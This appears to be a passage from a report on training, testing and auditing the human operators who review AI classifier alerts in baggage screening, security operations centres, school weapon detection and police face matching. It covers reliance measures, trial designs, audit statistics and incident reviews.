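The hit rate on fictional items is also a weak measure of performance. It was 88% at this airport, which probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on it also tend to do well in certification tests. But a screener who finds 44 of 50 items could have a true hit rate from 76% to 94%, so the result can't show whether the screener meets a minimum of 80%.

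Screeners can also raise their hit rate just by flagging more bags, as most did when Sterchi and colleagues told them to be more cautious. A screener afraid of remedial training could do the same. The record should therefore show how many ordinary bags each screener flags, since nearly all of those bags are harmless.

A checkpoint with a classifier can insert a training item into an image before or after the classifier analyses it. An item inserted afterwards triggers no alert, so the screener practises finding threats the classifier misses. With an item inserted beforehand, the screener mostly practises following correct alerts. Both kinds of practice are useful, so the checkpoint should mix them.

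If the system inserts 100 fictional threats each day before the classifier runs, and the classifier flags 90 of them, the screeners see about 400 alerts. A quarter of these show a real or fictional threat, but when the fictional ones are excluded, only 2.9% of the remaining alerts show a real threat. The counts on the screen must therefore leave out the fictional threats. The classifier's hit rate on fictional threats is also not evidence of how well it finds real ones, because it may react to traces left by the insertion.

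### Test alerts in SOCs and camera rooms

A SOC or camera room could borrow this method, although the design below extrapolates from baggage screening and would need a trial. A fictional bomb appears on only one screen, but a fictional intrusion or gun could make software disconnect a server or send police to a school. Several safeguards would reduce that risk:

- The testing software enters each test alert in a register before sending it. Response tools check the register and refuse to act on a listed alert. They treat anything missing from the register as real.
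- In a SOC, the alert concerns a decoy computer and account that nobody uses, so a mistaken response does little harm.
- A camera reviewer sees a recorded clip. The screen reveals the test the moment the reviewer validates or cancels it, before anyone can pick up a phone.
- If a real alert arrives, the test disappears at once.
- A supervisor outside the room knows about every test and can explain it to the police if something goes wrong.

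Test alerts could make reviewers hesitate over a real gun. Two tests a day is 730 a year, while most schools will never have a gunman, so a reviewer who sees a convincing gun would be right to think it is probably a test. Reviewers must still treat every alert as real. This is easier if the system reveals a test as soon as the reviewer responds, because each test then takes only a few seconds.

These tests check only the reviewer's decision. To check whether messages reach the right people, the organisation should run an announced drill with the word "exercise" in every message.

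### Letting trainees meet the system's errors

Letting people experience some of a system's mistakes is more effective than warning them that it makes mistakes. The main evidence comes from a Berlin research group that had engineering students look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis, and the students could check the readings themselves.

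In an early experiment, some students saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the readings more often when the aid reported nothing.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all their students that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the main session, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

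| Error in the main session | Only warned | Had met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Experiencing missed faults in training made students less likely to assume that nothing was wrong when the system gave no alarm, but no less likely to accept wrong advice. The group that had only been warned caught up after its first miss, so a single miss during the work itself taught them about as much as the training had. Screeners can't rely on learning this way, because they seldom hear about their misses. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students.

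A larger experiment confirmed that seeing wrong advice helps people resist it later. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students a similar task. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had also seen one at the start followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. Trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but the students who had seen it fail kept checking nearly all the readings they needed. The session lasted about two hours at most, so the effect could still fade over months of routine work.

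Checking the readings did not always prevent errors. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An exercise should therefore make trainees say what they see. For example, a screener could name the object inside the frame before learning the answer.

Learning to catch one kind of error doesn't seem to help operators catch the other, so the checkpoint needs exercises for both. Some should use unflagged bags that contain prohibited items. Others should use bags in which the classifier has framed a harmless object, including some with a real threat elsewhere in the bag.

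*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent over-reliance on decision aids, even in experts. But the later experiment suggests that exposure can reduce it, at least for a couple of hours.

Professional experience alone is a poor defence against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. A supplier's demonstration that shows only successes could have a similar effect on new operators.

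Too many errors during training could instead make trainees distrust the classifier. Screeners already dismiss about half of the correct alerts for hidden bombs. A course should therefore include correct alerts that look wrong at first, such as those for bare explosives, and should repeat that the classifier finds 9 of every 10 items.

### What face-matching courses achieve

Short courses in comparing faces don't seem to work. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested four courses used by police, passport and other government agencies. Two one-hour online courses and a half-day course did not measurably improve accuracy, though 93% of those who took the half-day course thought they had improved. A three-day course for police staff raised scores slightly on good studio photographs. On images like those in real cases, the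 trainees scored 72% afterwards, while students in a control group scored 71%.

The 11 face-matching courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed did little to warn trainees that they could make mistakes. Fewer than half taught that matching unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two mentioned studies of how often people get it wrong.

Telling people which features to compare is more promising. One such course has 14 slides and tells people to compare ears and facial marks such as moles and freckles. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* found that it helped even when faces were masked. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that this kind of training raised accuracy with unfamiliar faces by 6%. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* reports that courses lasting hours or days had either a benefit of around 6% or none.

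Training may reduce one kind of mistake but not another. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* cites an experiment in which people rated the similarity of 11 features before deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. They got better at recognising when the photographs matched, but no better at telling different people apart. Such training would help an officer who misses genuine matches, but it would not protect an innocent lookalike.

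Making the task easier may help operators more than further training. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images From* (2026) describes research in which professional examiners searched candidate lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With longer lists, they found the right person less often and picked the wrong one more often. In the Robert Williams case, the list had 243 faces, and the examiner chose the ninth.

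### Selecting people as well as training them

People differ greatly in how well they match faces. Facial examiners are specialists who compare features slowly, often for criminal investigations. Facial reviewers compare many faces more quickly, for example at borders. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability and may have had no training. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found that all three groups were more accurate than students on a difficult test, but that individual scores varied widely.

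A job title is weak evidence of skill. Towler and colleagues cite a study in which passport officers picking a person from a software-generated list were wrong more than half the time, as were untrained people. Reviewers don't seem to improve with years in the job. Examiners might do better because they get long mentoring and feedback, or because people with a talent for recognizing faces choose the work.

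Police forces can look among their own staff for people with a talent for recognising faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, tested 270 volunteers from the Berlin police. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers on laboratory tests did better, on average, on all five tests that used real police material. But the laboratory tests were not very good at identifying which individuals would do well. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat another officer about 62% of the time on the test with the smallest gap, and 83% on the test with the largest.

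A force should therefore choose its alert reviewers by testing them with images from its own cameras, including false matches from its own software. It should test the best scorers again on new images, since some will have been lucky. Talented people may still benefit from training. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, training improved accuracy by more than 10% on 55 of 80 images for super-recognisers and on 47 of 80 for other participants. However, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* warns that super-recognisers may let their expectations guide what they see.

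### Practice cases with known answers

Operators get a misleading picture of their mistakes from daily work. Suppose screeners could dismiss the checkpoint's 309 alerts and followed 58% of the real ones and 13% of the false ones, as in the experiment with electronics in trays. They would send about 44 bags to be searched, and staff would find 5 prohibited items. The screeners would learn of the 39 needless searches but not of the 4 items they had let through. Hearing only about needless searches would probably make them more reluctant to request searches.

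Practice cases built from past decisions would pass these errors on to trainees. The 4 dismissed items would appear as harmless bags, and trainees who spotted them would lose marks. Audits of cleared alerts can find some of the errors, but the organisation also needs cases whose answers it knows independently of past decisions.

Checkpoint staff can pack test bags, some with real prohibited items they have made safe, and run them through the checkpoint's own scanner and classifier. Trainees then see the alert, band and marked area that the system actually produces. A SOC can have its own testers stage attacks, and can include harmless alerts whose causes someone has already traced.

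A force can build a face-matching test from its own software's mistakes. Edakoth and colleagues did this with photographs of 2,087 known people, leaving out pairs of twins. The force would need a similarly large collection, because 500 volunteers form about 125,000 pairs, and software that falsely matches 1 pair in 100,000 would produce only one or two false matches among them.

Test cases should include some that trainees have never seen, because a trainee who finds only familiar items has memorised the pictures. Sterchi and colleagues used prohibited items, half of them familiar from training and half new, and showed each one both from an easy angle and rotated.

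Realistic threat rates make practice very slow. If 1 bag in 1,000 contains a prohibited item and each bag takes 5 seconds, a trainee would need 83 hours to see 60 items. It is more efficient to teach recognition with images, half of which contain an item, and then switch to alerts in their natural proportions. One day's 309 alerts include 9 real items and take 26 minutes to view. The trainee also needs to view a long run of unflagged bags, including one with an item the classifier missed, to experience how rarely anything turns up.

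### A course for the checkpoint

The first course could take about 55 hours:

| Part | Hours | What trainees do |
|---|---|---|
| Images without the classifier | 40 | Search for prohibited items, which half of the images contain, and see the answer each time |
| Bands and counts | 1 | Sort a day's alerts and learn the count for each band |
| The classifier's errors | 4 | Work through missed items, wrong frames and unfamiliar objects, along with correct alerts that look wrong |
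| A realistic shift | 4 | Handle five days' alerts and a run of unflagged bags at normal speed |
| Response and cancellation | 3 | Practise searches, handovers and the drill below |
| Tests | 3 | Take the five pass tests with new cases |

The first part of the training is long because a study of 5,717 screeners, cited by Chavaillaz and colleagues in 2019, found that detection improved rapidly during roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly after that. At the time, European rules required only 6 hours of image training and testing every six months. At that pace, a screener without a long first course would need more than four years to reach 50 hours.

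The cancellation drill uses a fictional bomb and an empty lane:

1. The trainer sends an alert marked "Exercise" to everyone on the usual list, and the supervisor starts to clear the lane.
2. An assistant forwards a screenshot of the alert to someone who is not on the list.
3. Two minutes later, a trainer playing the bomb specialist declares the bag safe, and the supervisor cancels the alert.
4. Everyone on the list stops and confirms the cancellation. The person with the screenshot should check the live status before doing anything.
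5. The trainer records when the last person stopped and who failed to confirm.

Some practice runs should introduce new information after an alert is cancelled, so that staff also practise reopening it. The checkpoint should keep records of each person's attendance and results. Baltimore County's schools could not produce such records after the false gun alert at Kenwood.

An hour of refresher training a month would meet the European minimum. Each session should cover new kinds of prohibited item. It should also include a recent miss and a recent wrong alert by the classifier, since nobody knows how long the effect of seeing its errors lasts. The checkpoint should repeat the cancellation drill twice a year, at least once without the usual supervisor.

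Screeners also need retraining whenever the model or threshold changes. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, 7.4% of alerts would be real instead of 2.9%, but the classifier would miss two items a day instead of one. Screeners who knew only that alerts had become more reliable might pay less attention to unflagged bags, even though those bags would be more likely to contain a missed item.

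A better model can make the operator's task harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images From* cites a comparison of older and newer face recognition software. Examiners made more mistakes with candidate lists from the newer, more accurate software because the wrong candidates looked more like the person they were searching for.

Before updating the classifier, the checkpoint should run its practice bags through the old and new versions and pick out those whose results differ. A one-hour training session can cover these bags and the new count for each band. If hardly any results change, a short notice may be enough. Otherwise, screeners should pass a test on the changed cases before using the new version.

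## Testing the display and reviewing decisions

Screeners who pass every training test may still make worse decisions with the classifier's help than the classifier would make alone. A trial before launch can reveal this. After launch, checkpoint staff have to keep looking for mistakes, especially missed threats.

### The better of operator and machine

A display can help operators and still be a poor choice. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people were more accurate with the system's help, but still less accurate than the system alone. A trial should therefore compare operators using the display with the operator alone or the machine alone, whichever does better.

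*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a screener does, this second difference was −0.27.

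The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team got both results with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
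| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The results in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* fit this idea. The average person matching faces with a system's help did worse than the system alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup gained from the collaboration. A trial should therefore report each operator's results as well as the average.

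*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, reports a similar pattern in newer experiments. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This is weaker evidence about X-ray classifiers because the analysis excluded simple predictive models, and because AI agents selected and read the papers with only small human checks.

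Both analyses found very large differences between experiments, so the averages can't predict what a particular display will do at a particular checkpoint, but they justify asking for a local trial. The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but a trial can test it by including a display that divides the work this way.

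If the law requires a person to make the decision, the machine alone may not be an option. The comparison is still useful because it shows how many extra mistakes the organisation accepts by having a person decide.

### A trial on the same cases

Suppose staff at the checkpoint want to compare two displays. Display A marks the flagged bags, and the screener decides about every bag. With Display B, staff search every flagged bag, and the screener judges only the unflagged ones.

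Thirty-six screeners each judge 600 X-ray images, split into three sets of similar difficulty. Each screener sees one set without the classifier, one with Display A and one with Display B. The organisers rotate the sets and their order so every image appears equally often in each condition, but no screener sees it twice. The classifier also scores all 600 images, which gives the result for the classifier alone. At 6 seconds an image, the session takes an hour plus breaks.

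The participants should be people who do the job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used lay people. In the newer meta-analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants. Hügli and colleagues found that explosives detection helped screeners only slightly when they already did well without it, and much more when they did not. The images should therefore include both easy and difficult threats. The time limit should match the checkpoint's, and some sessions should be at the end of a shift.

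The trial also needs enough machine errors to measure how screeners respond to them. If a set of 200 images contained 20 threats, a classifier with a 90% hit rate would miss only two. The organisers should add images that the classifier got wrong in past tests, because invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. They might use 40 threats per set, including 10 that the classifier missed, along with 20 false alerts.

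This mix is very different from a normal day's, when 1 bag in 1,000 holds a prohibited item. The trial should therefore measure how often screeners search each type of bag, so that the organisers can apply those rates to a normal day's bags. Suppose that screeners using Display A search 70% of correctly flagged bags and 10% of wrongly flagged ones. Suppose also that, with either display, they catch 40% of the items the classifier missed and needlessly search 0.5% of harmless unflagged bags. The next table also uses the earlier assumptions that screeners on their own find 80% of items and flag 5% of harmless bags, and that a miss is as bad as 200 needless searches.

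| | Items found, out of 10 | Needless searches | Correct decisions | d′ | Total cost, in needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 8 | 500 | 95.0% | 2.49 | 900 |
| Machine alone | 9 | 300 | 97.0% | 3.16 | 500 |
| Operator with Display A | 6.7 | 78 | 99.2% | 2.86 | 738 |
| Operator with Display B | 9.4 | 348 | 96.5% | 3.37 | 468 |

Display A has the highest share of correct decisions but misses a third of the prohibited items. Its total cost is lower than that of the operator alone, but only Display B has a lower total cost than the machine alone. Evaluators who left out the machine-alone comparison would have recommended Display A.

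Screeners may behave differently when threats are rare, so the organisers should repeat part of the trial with long runs of harmless bags. They can also compare fixed rules for combining the screener's and the classifier's judgements. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, tested two such rules on data from a real inspection site. They recommend the rule that favours rejecting bags where security must be strict, and the one that favours clearing them where traffic is heavy.

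Using the better of two measured results as the benchmark sets it slightly too high, because the better result is often better partly by luck. If the operator and the machine are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 4 percentage points, the higher result will be about 2 points too high on average. The organisers can avoid this by using half of the cases to choose the benchmark and the other half to make the comparison.

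### Measuring reliance

The trial should report d′ and the time per decision, but d′ can give the wrong ranking of displays when threats vary in difficulty. For example, if screeners find 80% of threats with a 5% false alarm rate on one display, and 88% with a 12% false alarm rate on another, d′ is higher for the first display (2.49 against 2.35). The slope-adjusted measure d_a, with a slope of 0.5, is higher for the second (2.23 against 2.10). Sterchi and colleagues estimated that slope from the confidence ratings of 124 security officers, and recommend using it when a study has no ratings of its own. A trial can easily collect ratings by asking screeners how sure they are.

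Neither measure shows how people respond to good and bad advice. In the next table, three shifts each make 100 decisions using advice from a machine that is right on 80 of them.

| | Day shift | Night shift | Weekend shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, out of 80 | 76 | 64 | 49 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Over-reliance: wrong advice followed | 80% | 20% | 95% |
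| Under-reliance: correct advice rejected | 5% | 20% | 39% |
| Override rate: all advice rejected | 8% | 32% | 32% |

The day and night shifts are equally accurate but need different help. The day shift needs practice at noticing the classifier's mistakes, while the night shift needs to reject good advice less often. A manager who sees only the override rate can't distinguish the night shift from the weekend shift, because both have the same rate even though one is right 80% of the time and the other only half the time.

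At the checkpoint, managers should calculate these figures separately for flagged and unflagged bags. In the experiments with hidden bombs, screeners relied on the machine too little for flagged bags and too much for unflagged ones, which a combined figure would have hidden.

If operators answer before they see the machine's advice, two more measures become available. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, which in words are:

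relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ all wrong first answers when the machine was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers when the machine was wrong

The meal-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why the first answer matters. When the AI was wrong, people ended up with a wrong answer in 358 of 486 cases (74%). That figure overstates their over-reliance, because in 264 of those 358 cases they had been wrong before they saw the AI's suggestion. They kept 109 of their 203 right first answers when the AI was wrong, so relative self-reliance was 54%. They corrected 200 of their 481 wrong first answers when the AI was right, so relative AI reliance was 42%. Their overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, still well below the AI's 77.5%.

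Both measures leave out cases where the operator and the machine were right from the start. People in that experiment abandoned a right answer in 62 of 1,193 such cases, so a trial should count these reversals too. Asking people for an answer before showing them the alert also changes how they work. If the final display will show the alert immediately, most of the trial should too.

### A pilot in Pennsylvania

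In December 2025, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania installed Wi-AI, a system made by CurvePoint, at five doorways. It looks for concealed guns by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that the system had 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in laboratory tests. Districts would sign a contract only if the system met certain performance conditions in a pilot. The annual fee would be $60,000 for the first three years.

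CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* reports that the school expected the system to collect data and train for 30 to 60 days. The launch was later set for late September 2026, but by November the school had switched the system off because it had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said of the hoped-for 95%, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the district will get its money back and keep using its walk-through detectors. CurvePoint chief executive Skip Smith said that Hempfield had been a test site and blamed "environmental challenges".

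CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* describes the decision as a delay, which seems fairer than calling it the failure of a live system. The school tested the product in its own building, kept its old detectors running and did not launch when the results were poor. StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons* reports that Smith had described a similar arrangement to early customers, in which the school and the company would agree on acceptance criteria and there would be "no risk to you" if the system fell short.

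The criteria could have been clearer and stricter. "95% accuracy" could mean that the system finds 95% of guns or that it is right about 95% of people. The promised 4% false positive rate would also have been hard for staff to manage. The superintendent of another pilot district said that a high school may have 1,000 students arriving within 20 to 25 minutes. At 4%, staff would get 40 false alerts in that time, or more than one a minute, and about 7,200 in a 180-day school year.

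A more useful agreement would cap each morning's alerts at the number staff can check and specify how many disabled test guns the system must find. Twenty test guns are too few, because a system that found 19 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from 76% to 99%. Somebody other than the supplier should run the test. StateScoop reports that nobody had independently audited Wi-AI when the other district, Chartiers Valley, began installing it under a five-year contract.

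### What to record for each alert

After launch, the organisation needs a record that lets a reviewer reconstruct each decision.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The screen as the operator saw it, with the image, marked area and wording | Judging the decision by the information available at the time |
| The score, the band, and the versions of the model, threshold and calibration | Telling a change in the software from a change in the operators |
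| The operator's answer before seeing the score, if the system asked for one, and the final answer | Measuring how the machine's advice changed decisions |
| The reason, chosen from a short list | Finding out what operators know that the machine does not |
| The times of the alert, the first look, the answer and each action | Revealing rushed decisions and long queues |
| Actions, messages and cancellations, with their recipients | Tracing what happened after the decision |
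| What the case turned out to be, and who established this, how and when | Calculating hit rates and correcting them later |

The last entry needs at least three options: "real", "false" and "nobody checked". If the form offers only "real" and "false", staff will record unchecked alerts as false, and any real threats among them will count as correct dismissals. The form should also record where the label came from, since a SOC's labels often reflect only its analysts' judgement.

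Some findings arrive weeks late, so staff should be able to add them to the record, but the system should keep the original entry. Because the records show faces and the contents of people's bags, the organisation also needs to set a date for deleting the records and list who may open them.

### Checking alerts that operators cleared

If screeners find only 5 of the 9 flagged items, as in the earlier example, the checkpoint's records will show 5 known threats and an apparent hit rate of 100%. The only remedy is to check some of the cleared bags before they leave.

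The low band is a good place to start, because a second screener clears most of its bags after another look at the image. Suppose staff search 300 of these cleared bags, chosen at random, and find nothing. The 95% upper limit is the highest share of bags with prohibited items, p, that would still give 300 clean searches at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

The checkpoint could truthfully report with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of cleared bags hold a prohibited item. But even before the second look, only 1 low-band bag in 239 (0.42%) holds one. A team that cleared every low-band bag without a second look would still have a 28% chance, (238 ÷ 239)³⁰⁰, of getting 300 clean searches, so the audit can't show that the second look achieves anything.

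A larger sample helps, but a good team leaves few missed items to find. With the earlier figures, a team that catches 80% of prohibited items on its second look and sends 10% of harmless bags for a search leaves about one prohibited item in every 1,070 bags it clears.

| Cleared bags searched | Upper limit if staff find nothing | Chance of finding nothing if the team clears everything unseen | Chance of finding nothing if the team catches 80% |
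|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 28% | 76% |
| 715 | 0.42% | 5% | 51% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost none | 6% |

A good team will usually fail a large audit if a single find counts as failure, so it is better to allow a few. If the checkpoint searches 1,500 bags and accepts up to two finds, the good team passes about 83% of the time, and the team that clears everything without looking passes about 5% of the time. At ten searches a day and 5 minutes a search, the audit would take 50 minutes a day for five months.

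Planted test items give a quicker answer. If staff send through 50 bags with test items that score in the low band, a team that clears every bag without looking will catch none. A team that catches 40 has a true hit rate between 67% and 89% for items like these. The result doesn't show how many real items get through, or whether the team would recognise a new kind of threat, so the random searches should continue. Planted items are the only practical test for unflagged bags, because it would take about 29,000 searches that find nothing to bring the upper limit down to the estimated 1 in 9,691.

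Another option is to have a second screener reread cleared images. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy* describes how two people may examine the same image when targets are rare, as in mammography and baggage screening. Rereading an image takes seconds, so a second screener could look at about 60 cleared images in the time of one search. The second screener should not know the first one's answer, since even a two-word label can shift a judgement. But rereading can't replace the searches, because a threat that looks harmless to both people will remain hidden.

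A SOC can investigate a random sample of closed alerts in depth. It can check a larger share of those on important machines, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. If it checks 1 in 5 closed alerts on payment servers and 1 in 100 elsewhere, each attack found on a payment server counts as about 5, and each one found elsewhere counts as about 100.

### Watching for drift

The scores may drift because the bags, the scanner or the software has changed. Staff should compare each lane's alerts and search results with those expected from its recent record, and run the same set of test bags through every scanner each week.

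| What staff notice | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts in every lane, with a smaller share of them real | Harmless bags have changed, for example with the season | Recalibrate the scores with recent searches |
| Scores shift in only one lane | A scanner fault or a new setting | Run the test bags and stop using that lane's scores until they look normal |
| More real items in every band, but unchanged results for test bags | The base rate has risen | Update the counts on the screen and the staff roster |
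| The classifier misses test items that it used to find | A fault in the scanner or software | Suspend the classifier until someone finds the cause |

Checkpoint staff should decide in advance which results will trigger a recalculation. In a week, the high band produces about 140 alerts, and at the band's 30% rate, 42 of them should be real. With chance variation, the number would usually fall between 31 and 53. If searches find only 25, the 30% rate is almost certainly out of date, and the screen should stop showing "about 6 in 20" until someone recalculates the rate.

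Checking many lanes and groups every week will produce false triggers. With 20 weekly comparisons, a trigger set at two standard deviations would go off by chance about 47 times a year. A trigger set at three would go off by chance about three times a year but would miss smaller changes. One solution is to have someone look into any result beyond two standard deviations and require action beyond three. A missed test bomb should lead to immediate action regardless of these thresholds.

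The alert-triage system by Chen and colleagues revises its instructions after a missed threat or a statistically significant fall in accuracy. It then learns only from the latest alerts, because old labels go out of date. For example, an address that once needed urgent attention may be harmless after the firewall blocks it. But discarding old cases also discards rare attacks, so a SOC that works this way should keep a permanent test set of past attacks that could happen again.

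A police force that uses face recognition should monitor false alerts by ethnic group, sex and age. To calculate the rate for each group, it needs an estimate of how many people from that group passed the camera. Ten false alerts among 1,000 people is a much higher rate than ten among 100,000. The force should also compare how often officers reject false alerts in each group, because officers may stop more innocent people from one group even if the software's false alert rate is the same for both.

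Suspending the classifier should not leave a checkpoint unprotected. Screeners go back to judging every image without it. At 10,000 bags a day, this takes nearly 14 hours of viewing, so managers of a checkpoint that normally uses automatic clearance must plan where they would find the extra screeners. Without a plan, they will be tempted to keep a faulty classifier running.

### Reviewing an incident

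Suppose a passenger reports that a knife got through the checkpoint in a low-band bag. The screener who cleared it looked at the image for four seconds and chose "umbrella hinge" as the reason. Before blaming the screener or ordering more training, reviewers should find out whether other people would have made the same mistake.

The reviewers can mix the image with 50 others and show it to ten screeners who haven't heard about the incident, with the same display and time limit. If eight of them clear it, retraining one person will achieve little. The reviewers then examine everything that shaped the decision:

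- **The screen.** Was the knife inside the marked area, and did the wording suggest that the bag was probably safe?
- **The procedure.** Did the second screener get an X-ray from another angle, as the response rule requires, or only the same image again?
- **Staffing.** How many images were waiting, and how long had the screener been working?
- **The classifier.** Why did the knife score so low, and do similar knives score low too?
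- **The operator.** Had the screener practised with this kind of knife, and did the screener follow the rule?

In this example, the log might show that the lane's second X-ray view had been broken for a week and that 38 images were waiting. Repairing the scanner and adding a person at busy times would prevent more misses than training operators on umbrellas.

The same questions apply to false alerts. At Kenwood High School, three people had correctly cancelled the alert, so reviewing their judgement alone would have revealed nothing wrong. The problems were in how the cancellation reached the principal and what happened next. Two high schools in Pinellas County, Florida, ended a pilot of weapons scanners after ten days because of long queues and too many false alarms. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* reports that the district found it needed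 more trained staff and had to adjust the scanners' sensitivity. Education Week's *Another use of AI pushed in K-12* (2026) quotes a warning that running these systems properly takes an enormous amount of staffing, training and accountability.

Reviewers should also look at a few ordinary decisions that turned out well. If half of the screeners who cleared harmless low-band bags also skipped the second view, the checkpoint has the same weakness whether or not a knife got through that day.

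The operator should see the findings first and have a chance to correct them. Other operators need the case and the lesson, but not the person's name. The team that maintains the classifier needs the image and the score, and the manager who sets thresholds and staffing needs the full report. The supplier should get enough detail to fix its product, and an outside inspector should be able to see the whole record. Anyone officers wrongly stopped should learn what went wrong and how to complain.

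Managers should keep these reviews separate from discipline unless someone deliberately broke a rule. If screeners can lose their jobs over a mistaken clearance, they will search more harmless bags to protect themselves. They will also choose whichever reason sounds safest, so the log would no longer show their real reasons.
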